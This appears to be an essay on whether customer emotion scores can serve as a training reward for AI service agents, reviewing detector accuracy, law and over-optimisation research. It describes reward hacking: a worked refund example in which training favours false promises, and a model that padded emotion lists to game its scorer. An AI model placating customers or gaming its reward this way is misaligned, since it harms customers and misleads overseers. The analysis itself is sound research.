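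Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, tested commercial software called iMotions on 148 Korean adults, again with video clips. The software's scores for joyful expressions agreed almost perfectly with a human rater's, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The correlation between positive expression and the joy people reported was 0.43. For anxiety it was 0.28, and for sadness it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.94 to a company that needs to know how well the scores match what customers feel. Agreement and correlation measure different things, though, so 0.94 and 0.43 aren't strictly comparable.

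Smiles are a particular problem in conversation, because people smile at each other for social reasons. In two field studies of judo winners cited by Barrett and colleagues, only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners produced the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy the winners felt. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers on video calls reported clearly different levels of anger, joy and sadness in conditions designed to arouse each emotion. But software found no significant difference in angry or sad expressions, and about as much facial joy in the anger condition as in the joy condition.

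Results are better in some settings. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* compares facial software with the self-reports of students using a computer tutor. The two agreed 75.6% of the time after the researchers grouped similar emotions such as anger and frustration. Agreement ranged from 84% for happiness to 7% for surprise, and it was more than ten points higher when students rated their emotion at the top of the scale. Software may therefore recognize a customer's delight reasonably well but mild disappointment poorly.

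The software first has to identify the facial movement. Barrett and colleagues put its accuracy above 90% for well-lit, front-facing, posed faces. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%, and a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms was below 0.65 out of 1. Better vision models have probably narrowed that gap since, but detecting movement more accurately doesn't establish what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues write that such technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

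### Voices

Most customer calls have no video, so voice matters more to service companies than facial expressions. *Machine learning for the recognition of emotion in the speech of couples* (2019) cites a 2003 call-centre study that separated negative from non-negative speech with up to 97.6% accuracy, but on unbalanced data. If 95% of turns are non-negative, software that always answers "non-negative" is right 95% of the time. In an older study of a stock-exchange help line, software that had to tell apart five emotions or attitudes averaged 68% accuracy.

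Researchers have mostly trained and tested voice emotion detectors on actors' speech. The standard collection is IEMOCAP, 12 hours of dialogue by five pairs of professional actors. Acted emotional speech tends to be more intense than natural emotional speech, and *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (2019) finds statistically significant differences between their features.

*End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, 2021) compared results from the same type of network trained and tested on IEMOCAP and on 440 real emergency calls. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for frustration. Its real calls came from an automated voice agent that phones eye patients for routine follow-up, which is close to customer service. The researchers played individual turns to language models that accept audio, or gave them the transcript,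 and asked whether the patient was frustrated. The scores below average the accuracy for each category, so a model can't raise its score by always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Chance | Actors | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four emotions, from sound (Deschamps-Berger) | 25% | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| Anger or neutral, from sound (Deschamps-Berger) | 50% | 81.1% | 76.9% |
| Frustrated or not, from sound (Michael and colleagues, best model) | 50% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
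| Frustrated or not, from transcript (Michael and colleagues, same model) | 50% | 74.8% | 66.7% |

Poor telephone sound does not seem to explain the drop. When Michael and colleagues degraded the actors' recordings to telephone quality, one model lost about a point and another gained three.

Short answers explain part of the gap between actors and patients. In the eye clinic's calls, 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP. The annotators heard frustration in one patient's "Some of the time" but not in another's. Across 30 calls, they heard frustration in 39 one-word turns, and each of five models working from transcripts caught only three or four of them. A rule based only on the number of words reached 57.3% accuracy overall. However, the figures in the table come from samples matched for length, so some of the gap has another cause.

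Software that listens to the voice can recover the short turns, but not reliably. When instructed to attend to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39, but it also raised 77 false alarms on one-word turns. With a neutral instruction, it caught 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from the same family, caught 4 even when instructed to listen. A company that upgrades its detector could lose this ability without seeing any change in the transcripts.

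Michael and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the clinical calls. It matched the best language model overall, at 71.6%, but detected none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls they added later. This failure is hard to interpret because the later calls differed from the first six. Only one person annotated them, and 11.5% of their turns were frustrated, compared with half of the turns sampled from the first six.

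When a detector misses a frustrated "No", it labels the customer calm, so an emotion reward would not penalize the reply that caused the frustration. Every figure here measures agreement with listeners' judgments, because nobody asked the patients how they felt after each turn.

### Written messages

In a text chat, software has no voice to analyze. Heusser and colleagues, whose reward formula subtracts the customer's expected reaction, also tested detectors on text. Their best detector classified tweets as positive, neutral or negative with 69.5% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for answering "neutral" every time. Language models have improved greatly since 2019, but the main difficulty in service chats is that a customer's words often don't make their feelings clear.

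When a customer writes "Great, another two weeks," a model given the fact that the parcel is already late can recognise the sarcasm, while one that scores the message alone may classify it as pleasure. But context does not always help much. When Michael and colleagues gave their models up to six of the patient's previous turns, accuracy from transcripts rose by only about two points. Adding the question the patient was answering also changed little.

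*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) offers the most relevant evidence on written service, because some of the customers reported their own emotions. The study collected 2,148 chats in Dutch and English from 179 participants, who brought invented problems with airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecom companies. Participants thought they were talking to an autonomous agent, but a human operator wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and outside annotators also labelled emotions.

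The two sets of labels differed notably, matching best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. When annotators saw gratitude, they agreed with the participant more often than they did for most emotions, which partly answers the worry that a detector mistakes politeness for feeling. But a customer can be sincerely grateful to a patient agent and still be unhappy with the company, and a single number from −1 to 1 cancels one feeling against the other.

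Operators clearly succeeded in steering conversations towards a negative ending, but conversations steered towards positive and neutral endings finished with similar emotion scores. Either the operators failed to make customers happier than neutral, or the customers did not show their happiness in writing. In both cases, a reward based on such labels would distinguish bad service from acceptable service much better than acceptable service from excellent service.

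Most of the participants' messages were neutral. Among the rest, the most common emotions were gratitude and desire, and desire has no obvious place on a scale from unhappy to happy. For example, a customer who writes "I just want my money back" may be furious or brisk.

### Combining the channels

Each channel misses something, so developers increasingly give a model sound, video and text together. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model of this kind to name emotions freely instead of choosing from a list. They tested it on nine collections of recordings.

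Its average score was 79.5 out of 100 with sound, video and text, 77.2 with sound and text, and 76.0 with video and text, so adding video to sound and text gained about two points. It scored between 79.2 and 88.3 on four tests of plain sentiment, which is closest to what an emotion reward uses. On recognizing emotions, it scored 74.3 on IEMOCAP and 63.1 on MELD, a collection of scenes from the television comedy *Friends*.

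The highest score, 93.8, was on MER2024, which comes from the same series of research challenges as some of the training data. Lian and colleagues checked that no recordings appeared in both, but it is still easier to score well on material that resembles the training data. None of the nine collections comes from customer service.

The researchers' training made the model better at naming specific emotions but slightly worse at judging sentiment. It tended to use subtle emotion words when "positive" would have been enough. It also learned to list many emotions, because the scoring rule ignored synonyms and every extra word was another chance to match the label. The researchers added a penalty for long lists, which stopped this and lowered measured performance by less than one point.

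*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared speech models on 35 collections in 15 languages. It found that general-purpose models without special training were worse than purpose-trained detectors at picking the single correct label, but better at reproducing how human opinion divides. The second skill may be more useful for mixed feelings. If six listeners in ten hear annoyance and four hear resignation, a detector that reports the split keeps more information than one that reports only annoyance.

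### Why annotators limit what a detector can show

On IEMOCAP, Heusser and colleagues reached 73.5% for four emotions using speech and transcripts together. The annotators who labelled the recordings agreed with one another 74.6% of the time. They chose from a longer list of emotions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they illustrate why higher scores on such a test eventually stop meaning much. When three annotators split two to one, the majority's choice becomes the correct answer, though another three might have chosen differently. Software that matches the label on those turns does so either by chance or because it has learned the habits of particular annotators.

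Heusser and colleagues also shuffled the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets, so the same actors could appear in both. Most of a service company's callers have voices that are not in its detector's training data.

Software can exceed the level of agreement between annotators, because it can predict their majority vote better than any one of them does. It has not yet done so on real calls. In Michael and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 83% to 89% of turns, while the best model was 71.3% accurate. The annotators had the advantage of being able to listen to the surrounding turns. Short turns were only slightly harder for them, with all three agreeing on 75.0% of one-word turns and 78.8% of the longest ones. People can evidently hear something in a one-word answer that the models mostly fail to use.

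Agreement with the customer is a further step, and errors accumulate on the way. Suppose annotators correctly judge whether a customer is pleased or displeased 70% of the time, and a detector matches the annotators 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the detector is right when both are right or when both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

A product advertised as 80% accurate would then identify the customer's feeling 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages are invented, and the real loss depends on how the errors are related. Developers could avoid the extra step by training detectors on customers' own reports of their feelings, as Cowen and colleagues did with video viewers. But they would have to interrupt customers or ask them to review the conversation afterwards, which loses much of the convenience of an automatic score.

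### Errors that depend on who the customer is

Random errors tend to average out over many conversations, but errors that fall on the same people every time do not.

Software can mistake a person's normal appearance for an emotion. Choi and colleagues inspected recordings with implausibly high scores and found that the software had registered some people's eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the resting shape of some people's lips as disgust. The researchers excluded seven participants for abnormal readings, but a company cannot exclude customers because the software misreads their faces.

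The same study found that differences between men and women varied by emotion. During the joyful clips, women's faces scored as more positive than men's, though the two groups did not differ significantly in the joy they reported. During the sad clips, women reported more sadness than men, but their faces scored no differently. Software that relied on facial scores alone would overrate women's joy relative to men's and miss the difference in sadness. For anxiety, facial scores correlated with self-reports among men (0.31) but not reliably among women (0.11).

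Many facial expressions seem to have fairly stable meanings across cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 kinds of expression had highly similar meanings. Some remote communities are exceptions. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners associate with fear.

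The intensity of emotional expression varies more across cultures. Cowen and colleagues found that Japanese participants showed many emotions, including joy and disgust, much less intensely than North Americans and Europeans. Models trained in Japan or the United States lost accuracy when applied in the other country, and adjusting for each country's usual intensity restored much of the lost accuracy. A detector without that adjustment would record contented Japanese customers as nearly neutral.

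The right reward formula can remove some of these errors. If a customer's eyebrows always lower the score by 0.2, rewarding the change since the last turn cancels the error, because it affects both turns equally. Muted expression is harder to correct. If a customer's face moves half as much as other people's, the score changes half as much, so the agent gets half the reward for pleasing that customer equally well.

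Accents can cause errors in emotion detectors that read transcripts, because speech recognition generally makes more mistakes with accents that were rare in its training data. When Heusser and colleagues simulated transcripts with 6% of the words wrong, accuracy from text alone on the IEMOCAP dataset fell from 70.9% to 68.5%. That loss is modest, but strongly accented speech over a bad line can produce many more transcription errors.

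There is much less direct evidence on disabled customers, but it is easy to see how detectors would misread them. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement and flatten the voice, and a stroke can slur speech or paralyse one side of the face. A detector that treats typical movement and intonation as signs of feeling will misread these customers on every call. Text avoids this problem, but a customer who types with difficulty will send short messages, which detectors handle worst.

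### How the law treats these scores

EU lawmakers took a similar view in Recital 44 of the AI Act (2024), which lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the shortcomings of emotion recognition. These correspond to three of Barrett and colleagues' four criteria.

The Act is strictest at work and in education, where it has banned AI systems that infer emotions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025), a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger or impatience. Software that scores both voices on a call with a human agent is therefore unlawful when it scores the employee's emotions. When an AI service agent takes the call, there may be no employee on the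 line for the ban to protect.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, starting on 2 August 2026. The Act's recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, so companies can't avoid this duty by saying that their product only measures satisfaction. The Act also classifies emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, which brings heavier obligations, such as testing and documentation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those heavier obligations.

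All of these rules depend on biometric data, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data. Faces and voices qualify but written words do not, so the Commission's guidelines leave sentiment analysis of text outside the ban. The guidelines do treat typing rhythm as biometric, so the definition would cover a chat system that measured how hard or fast a customer typed. This is a little odd given the evidence, since the law is least restrictive for transcripts and chats, where Michael and colleagues found that detectors missed almost all short expressions of frustration.

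General data protection law applies whichever channel a company uses. In February 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, for analysing recorded customer service calls. The bank's software looked for keywords and signs of emotion and ranked dissatisfied customers so that staff could decide whom to call back. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in improving service and keeping customers. The authority found that the bank had not properly weighed that interest against its customers' rights, had not told callers about the emotional analysis, and had given them no effective way to object. A company that trains an agent on its customers' recorded calls or text chats would have to answer the same objections.

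## Does a pleased customer mean a solved problem?

Even an emotion score that always matched what the customer felt would be a bad reward if customers often felt good about unsolved problems or bad about solved ones. Researchers who study human service staff have measured how closely customers' moods correlate with outcomes in real conversations, and have run experiments that change a customer's mood while the outcome stays the same.

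### Mood in real service chats

On average, customers sound happier when their problems get solved. *Studying Emotions in Service by Analyzing Digital Traces Data* (Rafaeli, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2019) used chats with human agents from LivePerson, a company that runs a chat platform for other firms. Software scored the emotion in every customer message from −7 to +7, and customers said in a survey afterwards whether the chat had resolved their query. In a sample of 390,438 chats with a telecommunications company, positive emotion appeared earlier when customers said their query had been resolved. Satisfaction ratings showed a similar pattern in 6,973 chats with an air travel company. Customers who later gave the agent top marks grew more positive as the chat went on, while the scores of those who gave the lowest mark stayed low throughout.

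These results are averages plotted as curves, without effect sizes or significance tests, so they don't show how often one customer's mood correctly indicates whether that customer's problem was solved. I don't expect it to be very often, because most customers are pleasant most of the time. At a retailer in the same data, 57% of chats contained only positive emotion and 5% only negative. At the air travel company, the average customer's score began slightly below zero and ended at about +0.7, on a scale that runs to +7. Some of that small positive score is probably routine thanks and goodbyes, and people also thank agents who tried to help but failed.

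Other studies of chats also find that mood predicts ratings. Ashtar, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Affect-as-Information*, scored 301,280 messages from 23,645 chats. The customer's average mood, best moment and final mood each helped to explain the satisfaction rating. The human agent's tone explained a further part of it, which the researchers attribute to staff knowing what quality of service they have delivered. So even for predicting a rating, the customer's mood missed information that the agent had. Park, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs*, also linked the mood of a conversation to satisfaction in more than 170,000 support chats. Auguste, Charlet and colleagues (2018), in *Évaluation automatique de la satisfaction client à partir de conversations*, built neural networks to estimate satisfaction from chats, and described the task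 as still a challenge, partly because chats are interactive.

A satisfaction rating does not show that the problem was solved, and only the telecommunications data above compare mood with resolution. In those data, "resolved" means that the customer said so in a survey after the chat. The customer who was promised an impossible refund on day 45 would say yes. Repeat contacts about the same problem would be more informative. LivePerson's records carry an anonymous code for each customer, which would make it possible to check for repeat contacts, but Rafaeli and colleagues do not report them.

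Correlations like these also cannot separate the effect of the solution from the effect of the conversation. Easy requests get solved and leave people cheerful, and skilled agents may both solve more problems and have better manners. To test whether the conversation alone can lift a customer's mood, researchers have to hold the outcome fixed and vary the conversation.

### The same outcome, a different mood

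*How Frontline Employees' Relational Communication in Online Service Interactions Drives Customer Satisfaction* (Grewal, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes four online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants imagined that a delivery was several days late and the tracking system was down. They read a description of a chat with an employee and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In every version, the employee left the problem unsolved and ended by saying they would ask the delivery driver for more information.

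Average satisfaction nevertheless ranged from 1.70 to 3.68, depending on how the employee and the customer behaved. The employee's composure made the largest difference:

| Employee's manner | Customer's manner | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Tense | 1.70 |
| Tense | Calm | 1.76 |
| Calm | Tense | 3.12 |
| Calm | Calm | 3.59 |

A calm employee roughly doubled the rating without finding the parcel. Keeping to the task also helped, producing the top score of 3.68. Warmth was riskier because it raised satisfaction from 2.89 to 3.38 when the customer was also warm, but lowered it from 3.31 to 2.60 when the customer wanted to get on with the task.

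The parcels in the experiment were imaginary, and a customer waiting for a real one may be harder to soothe. The effects of manner were much weaker in the 879 real chats that Grewal and colleagues analysed. Satisfaction correlated with the employee's warmth at 0.18, focus on the task at 0.12 and composure at 0.09. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variance in satisfaction ratings. But real employees vary less in manner than the characters in the experiment, and few are as tense as the tensest character. A model in training can produce a much wider range of manners than a team of employees would.

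Customers respond more to some kinds of talk than to others. Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, separated talk about solving the problem ("investigate", "transfer", "because") from relational talk ("sorry", "appreciate", "hello"). They analysed 102 disputes between airline staff and passengers, filmed at British and American airports for the television series *Airline*. To measure satisfaction, assistants watched the passengers with the sound off and coded their faces, posture and gestures. The resulting measure is therefore close to what an excellent facial detector would produce.

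The estimated effect of problem-solving talk on passengers' visible mood grew from 0.11 at the start of a dispute, which was indistinguishable from zero, to a substantial 0.64 by the end. Relational talk weakened this effect. At the end of a dispute, the effect was 1.54 when staff did little relational talk and disappeared when they did a lot. Smiling and other displays of good cheer also weakened the effect.

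Marinova and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 568 recent air passengers listened to a recorded conversation about a missed flight or lost baggage. The customer got the same outcome in every version. More problem-solving talk raised satisfaction by 0.94 for the missed flight and 0.78 for the lost baggage, on a measure built from seven-point scales. Relational talk had no detectable effect when there was little problem-solving talk, but lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 when there was a lot.

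Sympathy did not win over passengers in a hurry, which is reassuring about one kind of placating. The finding on problem-solving talk is less reassuring, because passengers who heard more of it were happier even though it got them nothing extra. Marinova and colleagues take this to mean that customers value the effort of working out options, even when the result is no better. That may be so, but customers can judge the effort only from the words. Looking through five alternative flights takes work for a human agent, but a language model can produce a sentence about having done so whether or not it has.

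The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about warmth, probably largely because the customers' circumstances differed. Someone at a departure gate has less patience for pleasantries than someone asking about a parcel. Timing also matters. In the real chats that Grewal and colleagues studied, satisfaction was higher when staff began with the task and grew warmer later. Packard, Li and Berger likewise concluded in *When Language Matters* (2016) that staff need both warm and competent language, each at the right point in the conversation.

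### What an apology did for late Uber riders

Ratings in these experiments came right after the conversation. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) instead followed customers for 84 days. The experiment covered 1.5 million Uber riders in six large markets in 2017, all of whom had just taken a late trip. A trip counted as late if its delay was among the worst 5% for the city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after the first estimate. The researchers estimate that such a trip reduces a rider's later spending by 5% to 10%.

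An hour after the trip, Uber sent most of the riders an email containing a $5 coupon, an apology or both. A control group got no email. The most basic of the three apologies said that the trip had taken longer than Uber estimated and that this was "not ok". Another admitted fault for the estimate. The third made a commitment: "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on".

The table shows the estimated change in riders' spending compared with the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons.

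| Email | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology admitting fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology with a commitment | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Apology admitting fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Apology with a commitment and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Apologies without a coupon had no measurable effect in the first week, but by day 84 they had, taken together, significantly reduced spending. The coupon helped, though it recovered only a small part of what the late trip had cost Uber. Adding an apology to the coupon made little difference, and adding a commitment seems to have cancelled the coupon's benefit by the end.

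Some riders later had a second and third late trip, and Halperin and colleagues randomly chose which of them got another apology. A second apology with a coupon had no significant effect. Among riders who had three late trips, those who got a third such apology spent less than those who got only two.

The researchers explain this with a model in which an apology is a signal. After a late trip, the customer has some belief *b* about how likely it is that the company is trustworthy, and stays if *b* is higher than the likely quality of the alternatives. What the apology achieves is the difference it makes to that belief:

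Δb = b(with apology) − b(without apology)

If apologising costs nothing, bad companies will do it as readily as good ones. Customers then can't tell from an apology which kind of company they are dealing with, and Δb is close to zero. A coupon is a more convincing signal because it costs money. An apology can also work as a promise to do better. It may raise *b* for a while, but another late trip breaks the promise and leaves *b* lower than if the company had not apologised. On this account, a service agent's fluent apology should be worth very little to a customer who thinks about it, since the agent can apologise to everyone for free.

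The experiment provides only limited evidence about placating customers. Halperin and colleagues measured spending, not mood, so they could have missed a brief improvement in how riders felt. Only about 30% of recipients opened the emails, which would dilute any effect of the wording, and an apology may work differently in a conversation than in an email. But the researchers also describe an experiment at Via, another ride-sharing firm, in which an apology without a coupon again had no significant effect.

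Halperin and colleagues also describe a study that points the other way, in which Abeler and colleagues (2010) found that a plain apology persuaded more unhappy customers on an auction website to change a bad rating than an offer of money did. The money was conditional on changing the rating, so it may have looked like a bribe. But Halperin and colleagues suggest another reason, that customers give up almost nothing by changing a rating. If they are right, words can improve what customers say about a company more easily than what they do about it, and an emotion score belongs with what they say.

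### Cheerful chatbots

People may react differently to warmth from a machine than from a person. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) tested this in *Bots with Feelings*. They expected a chatbot's cheerfulness to have two opposing effects. Customers might catch it, as they do from people, or find it jarring because they don't expect a machine to have feelings.

Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) summarises the three experiments. In the first, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. Words such as "delighted" and extra exclamation points raised the ratings of agents that participants believed were human, but had no effect on the ratings of bots. In the second, 88 people returned a textbook to a bot. Those who wanted a friendly exchange tended to like the cheerful version, while those who wanted a transaction rated it worse than the neutral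 one. The third experiment, with 177 students, supported the explanation that emotion from a bot violates people's expectations.

These samples are small, and the first was split four ways, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit from cheerful bots. People have also had several more years to get used to chatbots that express feelings. Three other experiments, with 643 participants in all, found that people saw chatbots using empathic language as warmer and more competent, and were more satisfied with them. The results are compatible if empathy and cheerfulness are different. "I'm sorry, that's a long time to wait" responds to the customer's trouble, whereas "I'm delighted to help!" does not. *The interpersonal effects of emotion intensity in customer service* (Cheshin, Amit and van Kleef, 2018) found that with human attendants, too, customers' trust and satisfaction depend on whether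 the emotion seems appropriate and authentic.

Customers' mood can still be manipulated, although crude attempts often fail. Training that rewards mood would drop the crude attempts and keep the ones that work.

### Where mood and resolution part

The mismatches fall into a handful of recognisable cases. The moods in the table are typical ones, and individual customers will differ.

| Case | Example | Mood at the end | Resolved? |
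|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | The agent refuses a refund on day 45 and offers a warranty repair | Disappointed | Yes |
| Bad news | A storm cancels a flight, and the agent books the next one available | Upset | Yes |
| Promise that fails later | The agent promises a refund that never arrives | Relieved | No |
| Calm without a remedy | The agent kindly says that someone will look into a lost parcel, and nobody does | Soothed | No |
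| Anger brought from elsewhere | A customer who has just argued with a courier asks for a change of address and gets it | Angry | Yes |
| Solved problem, tired customer | The agent corrects a bill after forty minutes and three requests for the account number | Flat or irritated | Yes |

Some mismatches between a customer's emotion and whether the problem was solved are more dangerous for training than others. Anger that the customer brings from elsewhere is mostly noise, because the customer would be angry whatever the agent replied. Comparing several replies to the same message, as LUSTER does, removes that noise.

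When an agent correctly refuses a request or delivers bad news, the customer's low mood does depend on the reply, because only a dishonest reply would avoid disappointing them. These situations are not rare enough for a company to ignore. No agent can make a late Uber trip arrive on time, for example, and Grewal and colleagues point out that in some businesses, such as airlines, a resolution as the customer would define it may not be possible.

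A promise that fails later is the hardest case for better detectors to solve, because the customer's relief is real. The customer is wrong about the refund, and no measurement of feeling can check that belief. The calm employee in the parcel experiment leaves the customer in a milder version of the same position. Participants gave their ratings after hearing that someone would ask the driver, but before anyone could know whether it would help.

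Mood may be the better measure when a customer's problem is solved but the long call has left them tired. If one agent corrects a bill in forty minutes and another does it in five, the second agent's customer has had better service. An emotion score can reflect that difference, which is lost if both cases are simply recorded as "resolved".

### Why the mood is still worth knowing

Frustration often means that something has gone wrong. Ashtar and colleagues found that emotion predicted satisfaction better in conversations about a service failure than in others. Bad moods are also much rarer than good ones in service chats, so a bad mood is probably more informative. In the steered chats that Labat and colleagues collected, customers' messages likewise revealed bad service much more clearly than excellent service. A customer who becomes angry halfway through a conversation has often just had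 to repeat something or received an answer to a question they didn't ask.

Being heard also has some value of its own. A passenger whose flight is cancelled is better off with an agent who takes the problem seriously than with one who doesn't, even if both book the same seat. The auction customers who changed their ratings after an apology received nothing else, so presumably the apology meant something to them. A reward based only on resolutions would score a curt agent and a considerate one equally. Soothing a customer is a problem when it takes the place of a remedy, but not when the agent also fixes the bill.

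Some of the satisfaction in the parcel experiment may even have been reasonable. Customers have some reason to trust that someone will ring the driver when the employee sounds calm, and reason to doubt it when the employee sounds tense and confused. If calm human agents are also the ones who follow up, the customer's mood predicts the outcome fairly well. The prediction is less reliable when an agent's manner is a weaker guide to what the agent then does.

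Finally, a calmer customer can be easier to help. *Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents* (Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, 2019) reports that in 145,995 chats, human agents replied more slowly when customers expressed more emotion. In the LivePerson data, replies were fastest after neutral messages, a little slower after positive ones and slower still after negative ones. An AI service agent does not need time to recover from an insult, so this benefit of calming people may not carry over. But the customer still has to do part of the work. A customer furious about a refused refund may close the chat before reading the offer of a repair, or refuse to look for the serial number. An agent that first gets the customer to listen has a better chance of arranging the repair.

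## Why can a useful score mislead once an agent is trained on it?

In ordinary service chats, customers who report a solved problem also sound happier on average. That correlation comes from the replies human agents happened to write. Training an agent on emotion scores changes the mix of replies, and the correlation can then disappear or reverse.

In the day-45 refund example, the four replies might earn these invented emotion scores, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.6 for (a), the correct refusal with a repair; 0.9 for (b), the false promise; 0.5 for (c), the warm apology with no help; and 0.2 for (d), the curt refusal. The policy starts with the same probabilities as before: 50%, 5%, 15% and 30%. Replies that resolve the problem then score 0.60 on average and the others score 0.36, so a high score is decent evidence of a resolution. But every reply that scores above 0.8 is a false promise. Training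 pushes the agent toward the highest-scoring reply, so it would favor the false promise even though the score is useful for judging a typical reply.

Over-optimisation is training an agent on a proxy past the point where raising its score stops improving what the developer wanted. It can happen even with a good proxy, if some replies score well for the wrong reason and the agent is trained enough to find them.

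### What the drift penalty does

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so that training maximises:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. The number β sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximises this quantity has an exact formula:

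new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks. In this interpretation, the customer's pleasure is evidence that the reply was good, and a small β gives that evidence more weight.

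Suppose a policy has only two possible replies, with these invented numbers. One resolves the problem, has a probability of 0.7 and earns an emotion reward of 0.6. The other placates the customer, has a probability of 0.3 and earns 0.9. With β at 1, the resolving reply gets a weight of 0.7 × exp(0.6) = 1.28 and the placating reply gets 0.3 × exp(0.9) = 0.74. The placating reply's probability therefore rises from 30% to 0.74 / 2.02, or 37%. With β at 0.3 it rises to 54%, and with β at 0.1 to 90%. In the last case, the average emotion reward rises from 0.69 to 0.87, while the share of problems resolved drops from 70% to 10%.

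Training multiplies the odds of placating by exp(0.3 / β) whenever the gap between the two rewards is 0.3, whatever the rewards themselves are. A low starting probability gives only a little protection. With β at 0.1, a policy that placated 1% of the time before training would do so 17% of the time afterward.

With just these two replies, any training on the emotion score does harm. A real policy also produces replies that are both unhelpful and unpleasant, so training can do some good first. Applying the formula to all four refund replies gives:

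| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) correct refusal, repair | 50% | 55% | 61% | 32% |
| (b) false promise | 5% | 7% | 17% | 64% |
| (c) warm apology | 15% | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| (d) curt refusal | 30% | 22% | 10% | under 1% |
| Average emotion score | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The early gains come from eliminating the curt refusal. With β at 0.3, replies that resolve the problem and replies that don't both score about 0.60 on average, so the emotion score no longer correlates with resolving the problem. Further training makes the agent worse, but the score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see three improvements in a row.

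The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real algorithms only approximate.

### The rise and the fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so a large reward model (a network that scores replies) stood in for them. The researchers used its verdicts to train much smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the small ones. The true score, which came from the large model, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

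true score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the drift, a reflects the early gain and b reflects the damage that builds up. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more training. In this set-up, the drift penalty worked like stopping early. It reduced the policy's drift but did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

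Random error in the score would shrink the real gains but would not explain the fall. If a score equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies that have moved away from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. An emotion detector trained on chats with human agents faces a similar problem when customers start reacting to replies that no human agent would write.

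More labelled data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M labelled comparisons behind the reward, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the permitted drift, whichever is smaller. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%. They recommend letting the permitted drift grow in step with log M, because allowing less gives up possible improvement and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

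Both experiments treat whatever the labels measure as the truth, and Gao and colleagues explicitly leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. That mismatch is the larger worry for a service agent, because labelling more chats would not stop false promises from pleasing customers.

### Detector errors that slow training and errors that steer it

The refund example assumed a perfect detector. Suppose instead that a detector recognises 70% of pleased customers and wrongly flags 20% of the others as pleased. If a reply truly pleases a share p of customers, its expected score is:

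0.7 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

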